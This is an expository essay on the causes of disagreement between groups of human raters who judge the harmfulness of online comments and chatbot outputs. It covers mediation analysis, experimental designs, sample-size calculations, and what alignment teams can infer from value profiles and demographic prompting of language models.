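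These clusters might also reflect a response style, such as a habit of choosing high numbers on any scale. One result counts against this fully explaining the link between values and ratings. The regions differed much more in loyalty and authority than in care, yet the researchers found no significant mediation for loyalty or authority. A habit of choosing high numbers should have raised scores on all the foundations and so linked all of them to the ratings, unless something else cancelled its effect.

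Davani and colleagues don't report a sensitivity analysis, but their results allow a rough one. Under the same assumption about the spread of care scores, the correlation between care and a person's average rating within countries is only about 0.12 to 0.16. A confounder that explained 12 to 16 percent of the leftover variance in both care and ratings would be enough to remove the indirect effect. Online abuse, a religious upbringing or a response style could plausibly be that strong, alone or together. An exact calculation would require the raters' moral scores, but Davani and colleagues' description of the public files lists only age, gender, socioeconomic status, country and region.

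Almost any adult in Australia could meet the language requirement, but in Egypt or Japan it favoured people with more education or more contact with foreign media. These people may have different values from their neighbours and may be more used to crude English. The regional gaps in the study could therefore be larger or smaller than those between the regions' populations. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may not represent these populations, but say they wanted to study the English-speaking crowds who usually label data for AI systems.

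Even among these raters, reading English well may have meant different things. In *D3CODE*, people in Oceania, North America and Western Europe marked about 6 percent of comments as ones they did not understand, compared with 2 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural sphere. Australians probably understood English at least as well as people in Japan, but they may have been more willing to admit confusion, while others guessed. Any guesses stayed in the data, because the researchers excluded only the comments that raters said they did not understand.

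### Earlier claims about attitudes

Researchers had used attitudes to explain differences between groups before. In 2003, the psychologists Gloria Cowan and Désirée Khatchadourian studied whether empathy, ways of knowing and interdependence mediated gender differences in attitudes towards hate speech and free speech. They were trying to explain general attitudes, not ratings of particular comments.

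Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, used two scales from that research to study ratings. They asked 641 people in the United States to judge 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing and five were in African American English. People who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful rated the anti-Black posts more offensive (correlation 0.45). People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated them less offensive (correlation −0.51).

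Racist beliefs therefore accounted for about 26 percent of the variance in people's average ratings of these posts. The difference between women and men, 0.32 standard deviations, corresponds to only about 2.5 percent. The attitudes may predict the ratings so well partly because the two are so similar. Believing that hate speech harms people is almost the same judgment as calling a racist post offensive, so it is hard to treat one as the cause of the other. Cowan and Khatchadourian had tried to explain that belief, whereas here it is used as a predictor. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, as they did in the study by Davani and colleagues.

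Even so, the results suggest how Davani and colleagues could have underestimated the importance of values. Sap and colleagues found that people with more traditional attitudes rated anti-Black posts as less offensive but swearing as more offensive. People with stronger racist beliefs also rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and more conservative people rated African American English as more offensive. The mediation analysis by Davani and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over 35 very different comments, so opposite effects like these would partly cancel. Purity could therefore be much more strongly related to ratings of crude language than its coefficient of 0.05 suggests, and weakly or negatively related to ratings of insults aimed at a minority.

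## Which study designs could show why groups disagree?

Researchers can't assign raters to a region or an ethnic group, but they can change almost everything else about a rating task, including the items, the information that comes with them, the instructions, and what raters are thinking about. If they apply a change at random and the gap between two groups is smaller with it than without it, whatever they changed was contributing to the gap. The quantity to estimate is the difference between those two gaps.

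### Changing the item

Many studies of raters use existing items without altering them. Li and colleagues regressed harm ratings on features of their prompts and found that child harm, self-harm and criminal activity went with higher ratings, while psychological and social harm went with lower ones. The prompts about psychological harm may have been milder or vaguer in other ways, so the topic itself may not have lowered the ratings.

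A factorial experiment avoids this problem by varying several features of an item independently. In this invented example, two groups rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5, and a coin toss determines whether each response contains a swear word.

| | Without swearing | With swearing | Effect of swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of group A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of group B | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
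| Gap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Half the responses contain swearing, so the overall gap is 0.5. Removing the swearing would reduce it to 0.2. A developer can act on that result without knowing why group B minds swearing more, which the experiment can't show. People in group B might value politeness more, or the swear word might be stronger in their variety of English.

They might also use a wider range of the scale for every subject. Researchers can check this by varying a second feature. If a dangerous error about medicine raises ratings by 1.0 in both groups, this habit is unlikely to explain why the groups differ over swearing.

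Researchers also have to assume that an edit changes only the intended feature, but deleting a swear word may also make a sentence sound less angry or less natural. Invented posts make such edits easier but may not resemble real ones. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes a content moderation experiment that used 700 post texts built from 50 templates. To judge how realistic these texts were, the researchers compared them with 24,783 real tweets. They also recruited extra Black and LGBT+ participants, which makes estimates for these groups more precise.

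In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), 2,622 Germans and Americans each judged eight invented posts, for a total of 20,976. The type and severity of the message affected their judgments more than its context did. Munzert and colleagues also found signs that partisans favour their own side, so a feature such as the political side of a post's author or target may push two groups' judgments in opposite directions.

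Other features have similar effects on both sides. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *Illusory interparty disagreement* that Democrats and Republicans largely agree on which hate speech to censor on platforms, although each side believes that they disagree. Dolan (2024) reports in *Democrats and Republicans may agree more on hate speech than you think* that Democrats still support more censorship in general. Two groups can therefore rank posts in the same order but have different thresholds for censoring them.

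The response format determines which of these differences an experiment can detect. Forced choices, where participants have to choose the worse of two posts, show how people weigh features and prevent any habit of choosing high numbers from affecting the results. But they also hide real differences in overall strictness, because a very strict person and a very lenient one can give identical answers.

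### Testing three explanations of a party gap

A well-chosen experiment can also test rival explanations. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) considers three possible reasons why Democrats want platforms to remove more misinformation than Republicans do. The parties might disagree about what is false, they might protect falsehoods that help their own side, or they might differ over whether platforms should remove falsehoods.

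The researchers showed each of 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false headlines in random order, one favouring each party. To remove disagreement about the facts, they told everyone that fact-checkers had found the headlines false.

| Share who would | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the headline | 69% | 34% |
| Report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Consider its removal censorship | 29% | 65% |

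The study varied which party each headline favoured, which isolated the second explanation, that people protect their own side. Democrats would remove 75 percent of the headlines that favoured Republicans but 64 percent of those that favoured their own party. Republicans treated both kinds alike. Protecting their own side made Democrats remove fewer headlines, so it can't explain why they would remove more than Republicans.

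After being told that headlines were false, participants still rated about 20 percent of them as accurate, and the parties differed.

| Share of headlines rated accurate | Favouring Democrats | Favouring Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| By Democrats | 25% | 11% |
| By Republicans | 21% | 32% |

On average, Democrats believed 18 percent of the headlines and Republicans 26.5 percent. Even if believing a headline always changed a person's answer from "remove" to "keep", this difference could account for only 8.5 of the 35 percentage points between the parties. The calculation ignores degrees of belief, but Appel and colleagues still found a large party gap among people who rated the headlines as inaccurate, and for eight headlines whose accuracy the parties nearly agreed on. The first result could be biased because people were selected by an answer that party affiliation influences, but the second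 doesn't have that problem.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from different preferences about removal. The researchers say these preferences could reflect deeply held values or cues from party leaders, but the experiment didn't vary either one.

### Changing what raters know

Groups may disagree because they fill in missing information differently. One online comment reads, "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." Raters who can't see the message it answers have to guess whether the writer is teasing a friend or brushing off a stranger.

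In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether more information helps. Raters judged the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages by marking a range of acceptable scores instead of a single number. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity, or how unsure individuals are. Disagreement between raters is measured by how much their ranges overlap, compared with the overlap expected by chance.

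Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, and one rater accepts scores from 0.2 to 0.4 while another accepts 0.3 to 0.7. Their ranges overlap by 0.1, which is half of the first rater's range. The share expected by chance is 0.4, because the second rater's range covers 40 percent of the scale, so the first rater's agreement is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The second rater's agreement is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. The disagreement score is the negative of their average, −0.075.

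Chen and Zhang recruited 25 people for each of three versions of the task. Each person rated 10 comments, so about five people rated each comment in each version. The basic version showed the comment alone, and another added the message it replied to. The third added five guidelines that other workers had written after discussing comments they disagreed about.

Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7 percent for the five most ambiguous comments, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2 percent for the five most disputed ones. Some of this would have happened anyway, because extreme scores from a small group of raters are partly due to chance, and the next group's scores tend to be less extreme. But that should have affected the context and guidelines versions equally, and the guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity for the most ambiguous comments, nor did context significantly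 reduce disagreement over the most disputed ones.

Adding context to all 50 comments reduced ambiguity but raised average disagreement by 3.54 percent. This increase (p = .026) did not meet the .01 threshold that Chen and Zhang had set in advance. If the increase is real, some people may have become surer of opposite judgments once they knew what a comment was about.

A fall in disagreement doesn't show that people's views have moved closer together. One guideline read "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", and a rater can apply that rule while privately disagreeing with it. Chen and Zhang also compared ratings from people who had not discussed the comments, so the experiment did not test whether discussion changes minds.

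Chen and Zhang did not compare groups of raters either. Researchers could test whether different readings cause a group gap by randomly assigning members of both groups to see the context or not, and then comparing the gaps. If the gap were 0.4 without context and 0.1 with it, missing information would account for 0.3 of the 0.4, provided the context only clarified the comment. Context can also raise a new issue. If the earlier message shows that the comment mocks a religious ritual, the gap might grow because the groups care differently about religion. In the study of 21 countries, half the raters saw a definition, which is a similar intervention applied to the scale instead of the item.

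### Changing what raters have in mind

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tried to influence the raters themselves. They asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to each rate ten short statements about immigration, religion or gender. The statements contained no slurs or threats but could carry a hostile meaning. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

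In a procedure called AXLE, 60 of the participants read about a local controversy before rating and discussed it with an AI interviewer, which asked up to five questions about their own lives. A language model turned their answers into a first-person story that they could reread while rating. The other 44 went straight to the ratings.

| | Without interview | With interview |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.78 | 3.12 |
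| Ratings of "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.111 | 0.066 |

The rise in harm ratings was significant (p = .029). Agreement fell less uniformly, dropping for statements about religion and gender but rising slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096, for those about immigration, which more than half of the participants rated. For statements about gender alone, the average rating hardly changed while the ratings spread out, so the interview seems to have raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

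Half the participants had personal experience related to their topic, such as immigrants who rated statements about immigration. Without the interview, their average rating was 0.20 higher than the other participants' (2.88 versus 2.68). With the interview, it was 0.08 higher (3.16 versus 3.08). As a rough estimate, the interview may therefore have narrowed the gap by 0.12, by raising ratings more among people without such experience.

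That estimate is very uncertain. The reported effect size implies that a participant from the interview group had a higher average than one from the other group about 62.5 percent of the time. If the averages follow bell curves, this corresponds to 0.45 standard deviations, so the difference of 0.34 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.75. With 30 people in each interview cell and 22 in each of the others, the standard error of the change in the gap is

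0.75 × √(1/30 + 1/30 + 1/22 + 1/22) = 0.30.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.71 to 0.47, so the interview could have narrowed the gap, widened it or had no effect.

Munir and colleagues also don't say that they assigned participants to the interview at random. People who have just described their own lives to an interviewer may guess that the researchers expect them to find harm and rate accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider the greater variety of ratings evidence against it. I would not rule it out on that ground, since people differ in how readily they go along with such cues, which would also spread the ratings out.

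The AI-written stories are another risk, because five of the 12 checked contained something that the participant's own answers did not support.

The interview did change the reasons people gave. In a sample of 24 participants, 51 percent of the explanations written after an interview drew on the rater's own experience, group membership or familiarity with similar rhetoric, compared with 21 percent of the other explanations. The share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 41 to 13 percent. This suggests that the interview reminded raters of things they already knew. A few questions are unlikely to change what someone values, so the experiment is better evidence about experience and attention than about values.

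### Changing the mediator

Even if researchers could change people's values at random, they could get the wrong indirect effect by multiplying the average effects from separate experiments on the treatment and the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention*, Keele, Tingley and colleagues use an invented population to show that the result can even have the wrong sign.

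| Share of people | Effect of treatment on mediator | Effect of mediator on outcome | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Both experiments would find a positive average effect, but the average indirect effect is negative because the treatment raises the mediator mostly in people for whom a higher mediator lowers the outcome.

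Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, propose designs that combine the two steps more carefully.

| Design | What researchers randomise | What they can estimate | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | The treatment in one half of the sample, and both treatment and mediator in the other | The average indirect effect | Setting the mediator has no other effect on the outcome, and no person's mediator effect depends on the treatment |
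| Crossover | The order in which each person receives the two treatments | The average indirect effect | Setting the mediator has no other effect, and the first round does not influence the second |
| Parallel encouragement | The treatment, and a nudge towards a higher or lower mediator value | A range for the indirect effect | The nudge works only through the mediator, and nobody reacts against it |

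In a parallel design, suppose researchers randomly choose which raters see the earlier message. In half of the sample, seeing it lowers harm ratings of a comment by 0.5 points, and the researchers suspect this is because it convinces raters that the writer was joking. In the other half, they also tell raters, at random, that the writer was joking or serious. If the earlier message lowers ratings by only 0.2 points in this half, whichever raters are told, then the other 0.3 points came from changing what raters believed about whether the writer was joking. Running the experiment in two groups would show whether this indirect effect differs between them.

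The subtraction works only if, for every individual, the effect of believing in the joke doesn't depend on the earlier message. It isn't enough for this to be true on average. Imai and colleagues describe a population where it is, but the subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true effect is 1.

Researchers who reject that assumption can still calculate a range of possible answers. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on an experiment about news stories on immigration. In the experiment, a negative story with a picture of a Latino man raised readers' opposition to immigration and their anxiety, which was the proposed mediator. In the simulation, the true indirect effect among people who saw that story was 0.301.

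| Design | Possible values of the indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Randomising the story alone | −0.175 to 0.825 |
| Parallel | 0.090 to 0.693 |
| Parallel encouragement | 0.026 to 0.718 |

Without further assumptions, randomising only the story can never show whether the effect is positive or negative. The other two designs did show this here, though the ranges are still wide. The true indirect effect under the comparison story was close to zero, and none of the designs could determine its sign.

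A crossover design keeps each person's own mediator value and switches the treatment. Imai and colleagues illustrate it with hiring studies that sent employers invented résumés with typically Black or White names. They suggest taking real résumés from Black applicants and changing only the names, so that the qualifications stay the same. Sending the two versions to different employers prevents the first from influencing the response to the second. Researchers could likewise change the user's name in a real chatbot conversation and show each version to different raters.

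### The exclusion restriction

Values are hard to set directly, so an encouragement design is the most realistic of the three for studying them. Researchers might ask a random half of raters to write about a time when someone protected them, hoping to strengthen their concern for care. The design assumes that the exercise affects ratings only through that concern, which is called the exclusion restriction.

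Let π be the effect of the exercise on the care score, b the effect of care on ratings, and d any other effect the exercise has on ratings. If these effects are the same for everyone, the exercise changes ratings by bπ + d. Dividing by π gives the usual estimate:

(bπ + d)/π = b + d/π.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that d, the exercise's effect on ratings other than through care, is zero. If the exercise raises care by 0.2 and care has a true effect of 0.25, ratings rise by 0.05. But if writing about danger also makes people look harder for harm, and this adds 0.03 to ratings, the estimate becomes 0.08/0.2 = 0.40 instead of 0.25. The error is d divided by the exercise's effect on care, so a weak exercise makes it larger.

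Imai and colleagues discuss a similar problem with writing exercises that aim to make people anxious before they answer questions about immigration. Some participants might take the exercise as a hint that the study concerns the negative side of immigration. Others might feel calmer after writing about their fears, which would violate the assumption that the exercise makes nobody less anxious.

*Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, 2015) uses a tax experiment by Lucia Del Carpio that shows how hard the restriction can be to satisfy. Telling people how many of their neighbours paid property tax raised payment by about 20 percentage points. To separate the possible mechanisms, the analysis assumes that a payment reminder affects payment only through beliefs about whether others pay. But a reminder could also prompt people who had forgotten to pay.

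AXLE could not serve as an encouragement for studying values either. It changed what people remembered, how relevant the statements felt and perhaps what they thought the researchers wanted. Dividing its effect on ratings by the change in any one value would attribute the effects of all these changes to that value.

The same objection applies to using region as the encouragement and dividing the regional gap in ratings by the regional gap in values. This would assume that region affects ratings only through values, which is the claim under test. Keele and colleagues make the same point about a job-training programme. Using the programme to estimate the effect of self-confidence on employment would assume that the training helps people find work only by raising their self-confidence.

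### Following people over time

When researchers cannot run an experiment, they can look for changes that happen on their own. Imai suggests using experimental designs as templates, and gives the example of Levitt and Wolfram's research on why sitting politicians tend to win re-election. They compared repeated contests between the same two candidates, first when neither held the seat and later when one did. The candidates' lasting qualities were the same both times, so they could not explain a change in the result.

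A panel study does this for raters by questioning the same people more than once. Let a rater's average harm rating at time t be

Yₜ = α + λₜ + bMₜ + error,

where M is the care score, λ is anything that affects all raters at that time, and α is everything about the rater that stays the same. Subtracting the first round from the second gives

Y₂ − Y₁ = (λ₂ − λ₁) + b(M₂ − M₁) + change in error.

Removing α also removes any constant influence of a religious upbringing or a permanent habit of choosing high numbers. Events between the rounds, such as online abuse, can still confound the result. The ratings could also change first and affect the answers about values.

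Measurement error is a bigger problem for changes in scores than for the scores themselves. Suppose 80 percent of the variance in care scores reflects real differences, and scores from the two rounds correlate at 0.7. If the errors are independent, the share of the variance in changes that reflects real change is only (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or one-third. The estimated slope would be a third of its true size. Longer questionnaires and longer intervals between rounds both reduce this bias.

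Migration produces larger changes, but people who move differ from those who stay. A visa lottery would solve this problem by randomly assigning the opportunity to move. If 60 percent of winners and 10 percent of losers emigrate, and winners later give harm ratings 0.1 points lower on average, the estimated effect of moving is a reduction of 0.1/(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.2 points. This estimate applies to people who would move if they won and stay if they lost, and it assumes that winning affects ratings only through the move.

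This would show that living somewhere changes how people rate, but not that values are the reason, because moving changes many other things too. Adults who emigrate may also keep the values they grew up with. Comparing siblings who arrived at different ages comes closer to measuring the effect of growing up in the new country, because they share parents and a destination but the younger one spends more of childhood there. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of age at arrival from the effects of birth order and current age.

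### A combined design

One study can test several explanations, but no single design tests them all. Suppose researchers want to know why raters in countries A and B disagree about a chatbot's responses.

In the first session, participants complete the MFQ-2 and answer questions about religion, education and online abuse. They give their ratings in a second session two weeks later, so that the ratings can't influence the measured values and the questionnaire is less fresh in their minds. In a survey experiment on immigration that Imai and colleagues cite, an interval of about two weeks left little carry-over between rounds.

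The second session starts with a few anchoring vignettes about concrete damage, to compare how the groups use the scale. Each participant then rates 40 responses. For 20 of them, chosen at random for each person, the participant also sees the earlier conversation. Participants in both countries rate the same responses.

Before collecting any ratings, the researchers register the main quantity they will estimate:

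D = (average of B − average of A, with context) − (average of B − average of A, without context).

They also register their rules for excluding participants and how they will interpret each result. It helps to be specific. For example, readers can tell that Appel and colleagues registered a mediation analysis for one of their explanations but not for another.

| Result | Explanation it supports | What could still mislead |
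|---|---|---|
| The gap also appears on the vignettes | Different use of the scale | The groups may sincerely disagree about the vignettes |
| Context narrows the gap | Different readings of the item | Context may raise new issues as well as clarify |
| The gap narrows when the groups' value scores are made equal in the analysis | Different values | Something else may affect both values and ratings |

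The researchers randomise only the context, so the results for the vignettes and for values both come from comparing people who may differ in other ways. The result for values therefore also needs a sensitivity analysis.

### How many raters would it need?

Suppose the gap is 0.3 points without context, and the researchers want to detect a halving of the gap when context is added, which would make D −0.15. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level, the size of D must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84).

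In AXLE, raters' averages over ten statements had a variance of about 0.75² = 0.56. Suppose 0.45 of this reflects lasting differences in strictness, and the rest is noise from ten ratings that each have a variance of 1.1. Raters' averages over 40 responses would then have a variance of 0.45 + 1.1/40 = 0.48.

The simplest plan would show context for all 40 responses to half the raters in each country and for none to the other half. D then combines four averages, so with n raters in each of the four cells its variance is 4 × 0.48/n. The required number is

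n = 2.8² × 4 × 0.48/0.15² ≈ 670,

or nearly 2,700 raters in total. Detecting an ordinary gap of 0.15 between the two countries would take only a quarter as many, because it combines two averages instead of four and needs two groups instead of four.

Showing each rater 20 responses with context and 20 without is far more efficient, because each person's strictness cancels when the researchers subtract one average from the other. The noise in that difference has a variance of 1.1/20 + 1.1/20 = 0.11. If people also differ in how much context affects them, with a variance of 0.09, the total is 0.20. The number needed in each country falls to

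n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.20/0.15² ≈ 140.

This design works for studying context because each conversation belongs to one response, but it would not work for studying a definition of harm, because raters would still remember the definition when they rated the next item.

The study also needs enough responses, because context will change the gap more for some than for others. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample of 40 responses adds 0.3²/40 = 0.00225 to the variance of D, however many people take part. The total variance can't exceed (0.15/2.8)² = 0.00287, which leaves only 0.00062 for differences between raters. Using 120 responses, divided into three sets of 40 that go to equal numbers of raters in each country, would add only 0.00075.

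| Plan | Raters needed per country |
|---|---|
| Context for all 40 responses or none | 1,330 |
| Context for 20 of 40 responses | 140 |
| The same, with conclusions that extend to similar responses | 650 |
| The same, with 120 responses in three sets | 190 |

If a fifth of the participants don't return for the second session, the last plan requires recruiting about 240 people in each country. The variances are guesses based on one small study, so the researchers should run a pilot and repeat the calculation before they register the design.

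## When does an alignment team need the cause, and when is prediction enough?

A two-session study with 240 people in each of two countries takes time and money, and a team can make many decisions about an AI system without one. How much the team has to know about a gap between groups depends on what it plans to do. A good predictor is enough to forecast next month's ratings, but a team that wants to close the gap by changing the guidelines, the scale or the model needs some idea of what causes it.

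### What each decision takes for granted

| Decision | Explanation it assumes | What the team needs to know | What goes wrong if the explanation is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast ratings of similar outputs | None | Whether the forecasts match fresh ratings | Nothing, while conditions stay the same |
| Recruit different raters | The panel is unlike the users | Which traits predict ratings and are over- or under-represented on the panel | The new panel misreads the same items, at extra cost |
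| Clarify the guidelines | Raters understand the question differently | How new wording changes the gap | The new rule settles a dispute about values without anyone having debated it |
| Add context | Raters fill in missing information differently | How context changes the gap | Raters still disagree, perhaps more confidently |
| Recalibrate the scale | Raters see the same harm and choose different numbers | How raters score anchors that they perceive alike | The correction deletes a sincere objection |
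| Let users set the model's behaviour | People want different things and will go on wanting them | Whether users who choose a setting get what they wanted | The setting means different things to different users |

Recalibration can do the most damage without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer withholds any response with an average harm rating of 3.5 or more. One response averages 3.0 in group A and 3.8 in group B, and group B's ratings are 0.6 higher across all responses. Recalibrating by subtracting 0.6 lowers group B's average to 3.2, so the developer releases the response to both groups. That is the right decision if people in group B use higher numbers for the same perceived harm. But if they do find AI outputs more harmful, the developer has released something they object to, and the corrected data no longer show their objection. Without the correction, though, the developer might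 withhold a response that group B minds hardly more than group A does.

Guidelines are harder to clarify when a word is ambiguous because people want different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers about how an AI model should behave, from people in 75 countries. The answers come from PRISM, a dataset that links people's survey responses to their ratings of chatbots. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. A guideline that defines truthfulness as citing sources would make ratings more consistent by adopting the first group's meaning.

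In the same answers, some people asked for guardrails and others asked for a model without them, a dispute that no rewording could settle. User settings might help where a guardrail protects only the user, and many participants already distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. Where a guardrail protects other people, the user's wish to remove it is not enough reason to do so. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", which would let people adjust a model only as far as shared rules allow.

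Changing who rates the outputs requires the least causal knowledge. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests whether a model behaves differently if its training gives weight to a panel chosen by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a representative panel, instead of to everyone in PRISM. The developer doesn't have to know why the panel's members judge as they do, but does have to choose which traits to balance. A panel that matches the users in age and gender can still differ from them in how much online abuse its members have received. According to the paper, few public preference datasets record demographics in enough detail for anyone to check.

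### The case for prediction alone

A team that only wants to forecast how people will judge an output can reasonably ignore the confounders and mediators discussed in the last five sections. If a model predicts that 70 percent of Brazilian users will object to a response, and 70 percent do, the forecast is accurate whether the objections come from religion, translation or a habit of choosing high numbers. Anyone can also check a forecast against new ratings, an advantage that causal claims from observational data lack.

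Some forecasts pass that check reasonably well. To test the criteria in *CoVal*, Hitzig and colleagues turned them into scores and asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60 percent of comparisons, both among those who had helped write the criteria and among 297 newcomers. When the researchers combined the rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the combined order for about three-quarters of the pairs. A developer choosing between two responses for a broad audience can use these scores without knowing why people prefer one.

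Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings significantly more accurately when they were adapted to individual raters using those raters' own judgments. It is harder to tell whether such a model also identifies the rater's values.

### Value profiles

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used two language models to predict a person's ratings. The first, the encoder, read some of the person's past ratings and wrote a short profile of the values that might explain them. The second, the decoder, read this profile and predicted the person's other ratings. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

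They measured how much a description of a rater helps by comparing prediction errors. The error measure, cross-entropy loss, is higher when the decoder gave a low probability to the answer that the person actually chose. The usable information in a description is

loss without any description − loss with the description.

Suppose a model predicts ratings with a loss of 0.90 when it has no information about the rater, 0.80 when it has the person's past ratings, and 0.83 when it has a profile written from those ratings. The past ratings reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.07, so the profile keeps 70 percent of the usable information in the ratings. Most of the loss remains in both cases.

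Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 percent of the usable information in all four of the study's large datasets. In one of these, ValuePrism, the "raters" were about 4,500 values, rights and duties rather than people. Profiles also contained more usable information than demographic traits in four of the five datasets that recorded such traits. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of American survey answers, where political affiliation predicted opinions very well.

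The researchers then sorted raters into groups that shared a profile. In DICES, a dataset of provocative chatbot conversations, two groups kept 60 percent of the usable information. One profile included "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm". With four groups, every demographic category was split almost evenly among the profiles.

### Why a profile can predict without naming a cause

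The invented rater B3 chose 5 for every response. An encoder shown those ratings might describe B3 as highly sensitive to harm, and a decoder would then correctly predict more 5s. The prediction would be just as good if B3 had a habit of choosing high numbers or had misunderstood the scale. Whatever is stable about B3 produces both the past and future ratings, so a profile based on the past ratings can predict the future ones even if the values it describes had no effect on either.

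The two DICES profiles describe how readily a person calls something toxic, which is close to severity in the Rasch model. Calling this tendency a "value" adds no evidence about its cause.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the decoder's predictions fit the profile it is given. They showed Gemini two profiles and the two sets of answers the decoder had predicted from them for the same question, and asked it to match them. Gemini was right 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Changing the profile therefore changes the decoder's predictions in ways that fit the new profile. But the experiment changed only the decoder's input, not any rater's values, so it doesn't show that those values cause the rater's answers.

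The researchers call the profiles "guesses about the underlying values" and acknowledge that several values could fit the same ratings, in which case the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. They also suggest letting people create their own profiles, for example through interviews. If people did this before rating anything, the profile would no longer come from the behaviour it predicts, although confounders such as online abuse could still influence both the profile and the ratings.

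A profile can be useful even if it isn't a true explanation, because users can read and correct it. A person who edits "dislikes profanity" to "dislikes insults" has told the developer what they want, and the developer can act on that.

### Predicting from demographic labels

Developers who have no past ratings from a group might ask a language model to answer as a member of it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models and ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy from 971 people. Each model rated a text with and without an instruction to judge it as, say, a Black woman. The study compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings that people in the group had given.

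For models trained to follow instructions, the profiles made almost no difference on average, but they moved predictions closer to the ratings of White people and men and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The largest losses in accuracy were on offensiveness. On the five-step scale, a profile of a Black rater moved predictions about 0.3 of a step further from Black raters' judgments, and a profile of a Black woman about 0.35 of a step further. Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. Education fits that description less well, because predictions improved for people with only a high school education and worsened for people with graduate degrees.

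This table converts their results for offensiveness to points on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Actual difference from the average rater | Change when an instruction-tuned model receives the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters and predicted one for women that didn't exist. These predictions seem to reflect a stereotype about who takes offence. Even a change of the right size can make a prediction worse. Suppose the average rater gives a comment 2.0, a group gives it 2.2, and a model without a profile predicts 2.4. If adding the group's profile correctly raises the prediction by 0.2, it becomes 2.6 and its error doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. In the study, the models whose offensiveness ratings rose most also lost the most accuracy.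 Base models, which have not had instruction training, improved for every group, partly because their ratings were too high without profiles and the profiles lowered them.

Newer models have similar trouble with opinions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6-sol, the profiles of 640 invented South Koreans and asked the models eight policy questions from national surveys. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, GPT-6-sol's answers matched the direction of the real survey gap 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. Among the 39 comparisons where the real gap exceeded five percentage points, its answers matched the direction 14 times and reversed it 19 times.

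Adding demographic traits to the profiles reduced the average error against the survey from 41 percentage points with no profile to 30, and adding a full life story left it at 31. But the profiles did not make the differences between groups more accurate. The simulated people were also too alike. On one questionnaire, two simulated people with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people.

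Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, and policy opinions differ from harm ratings, so a different set-up might do better. Still, both studies show the same main weakness. Demographic traits predict group averages better than individual ratings, but a developer has to learn those averages from people in the group. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting cannot replace recruiting those people.

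### When good predictions stop working

A predictor can fail on new kinds of content because the old content didn't separate two explanations for the same ratings. Suppose every insulting reply in a dataset also contains swearing. One rater objects to the insults and another to the swearing, so they give the same ratings and receive the same profile. If the next version of the chatbot insults people politely, the first rater will still object and the second may not, but the predictor will predict the same ratings for both.

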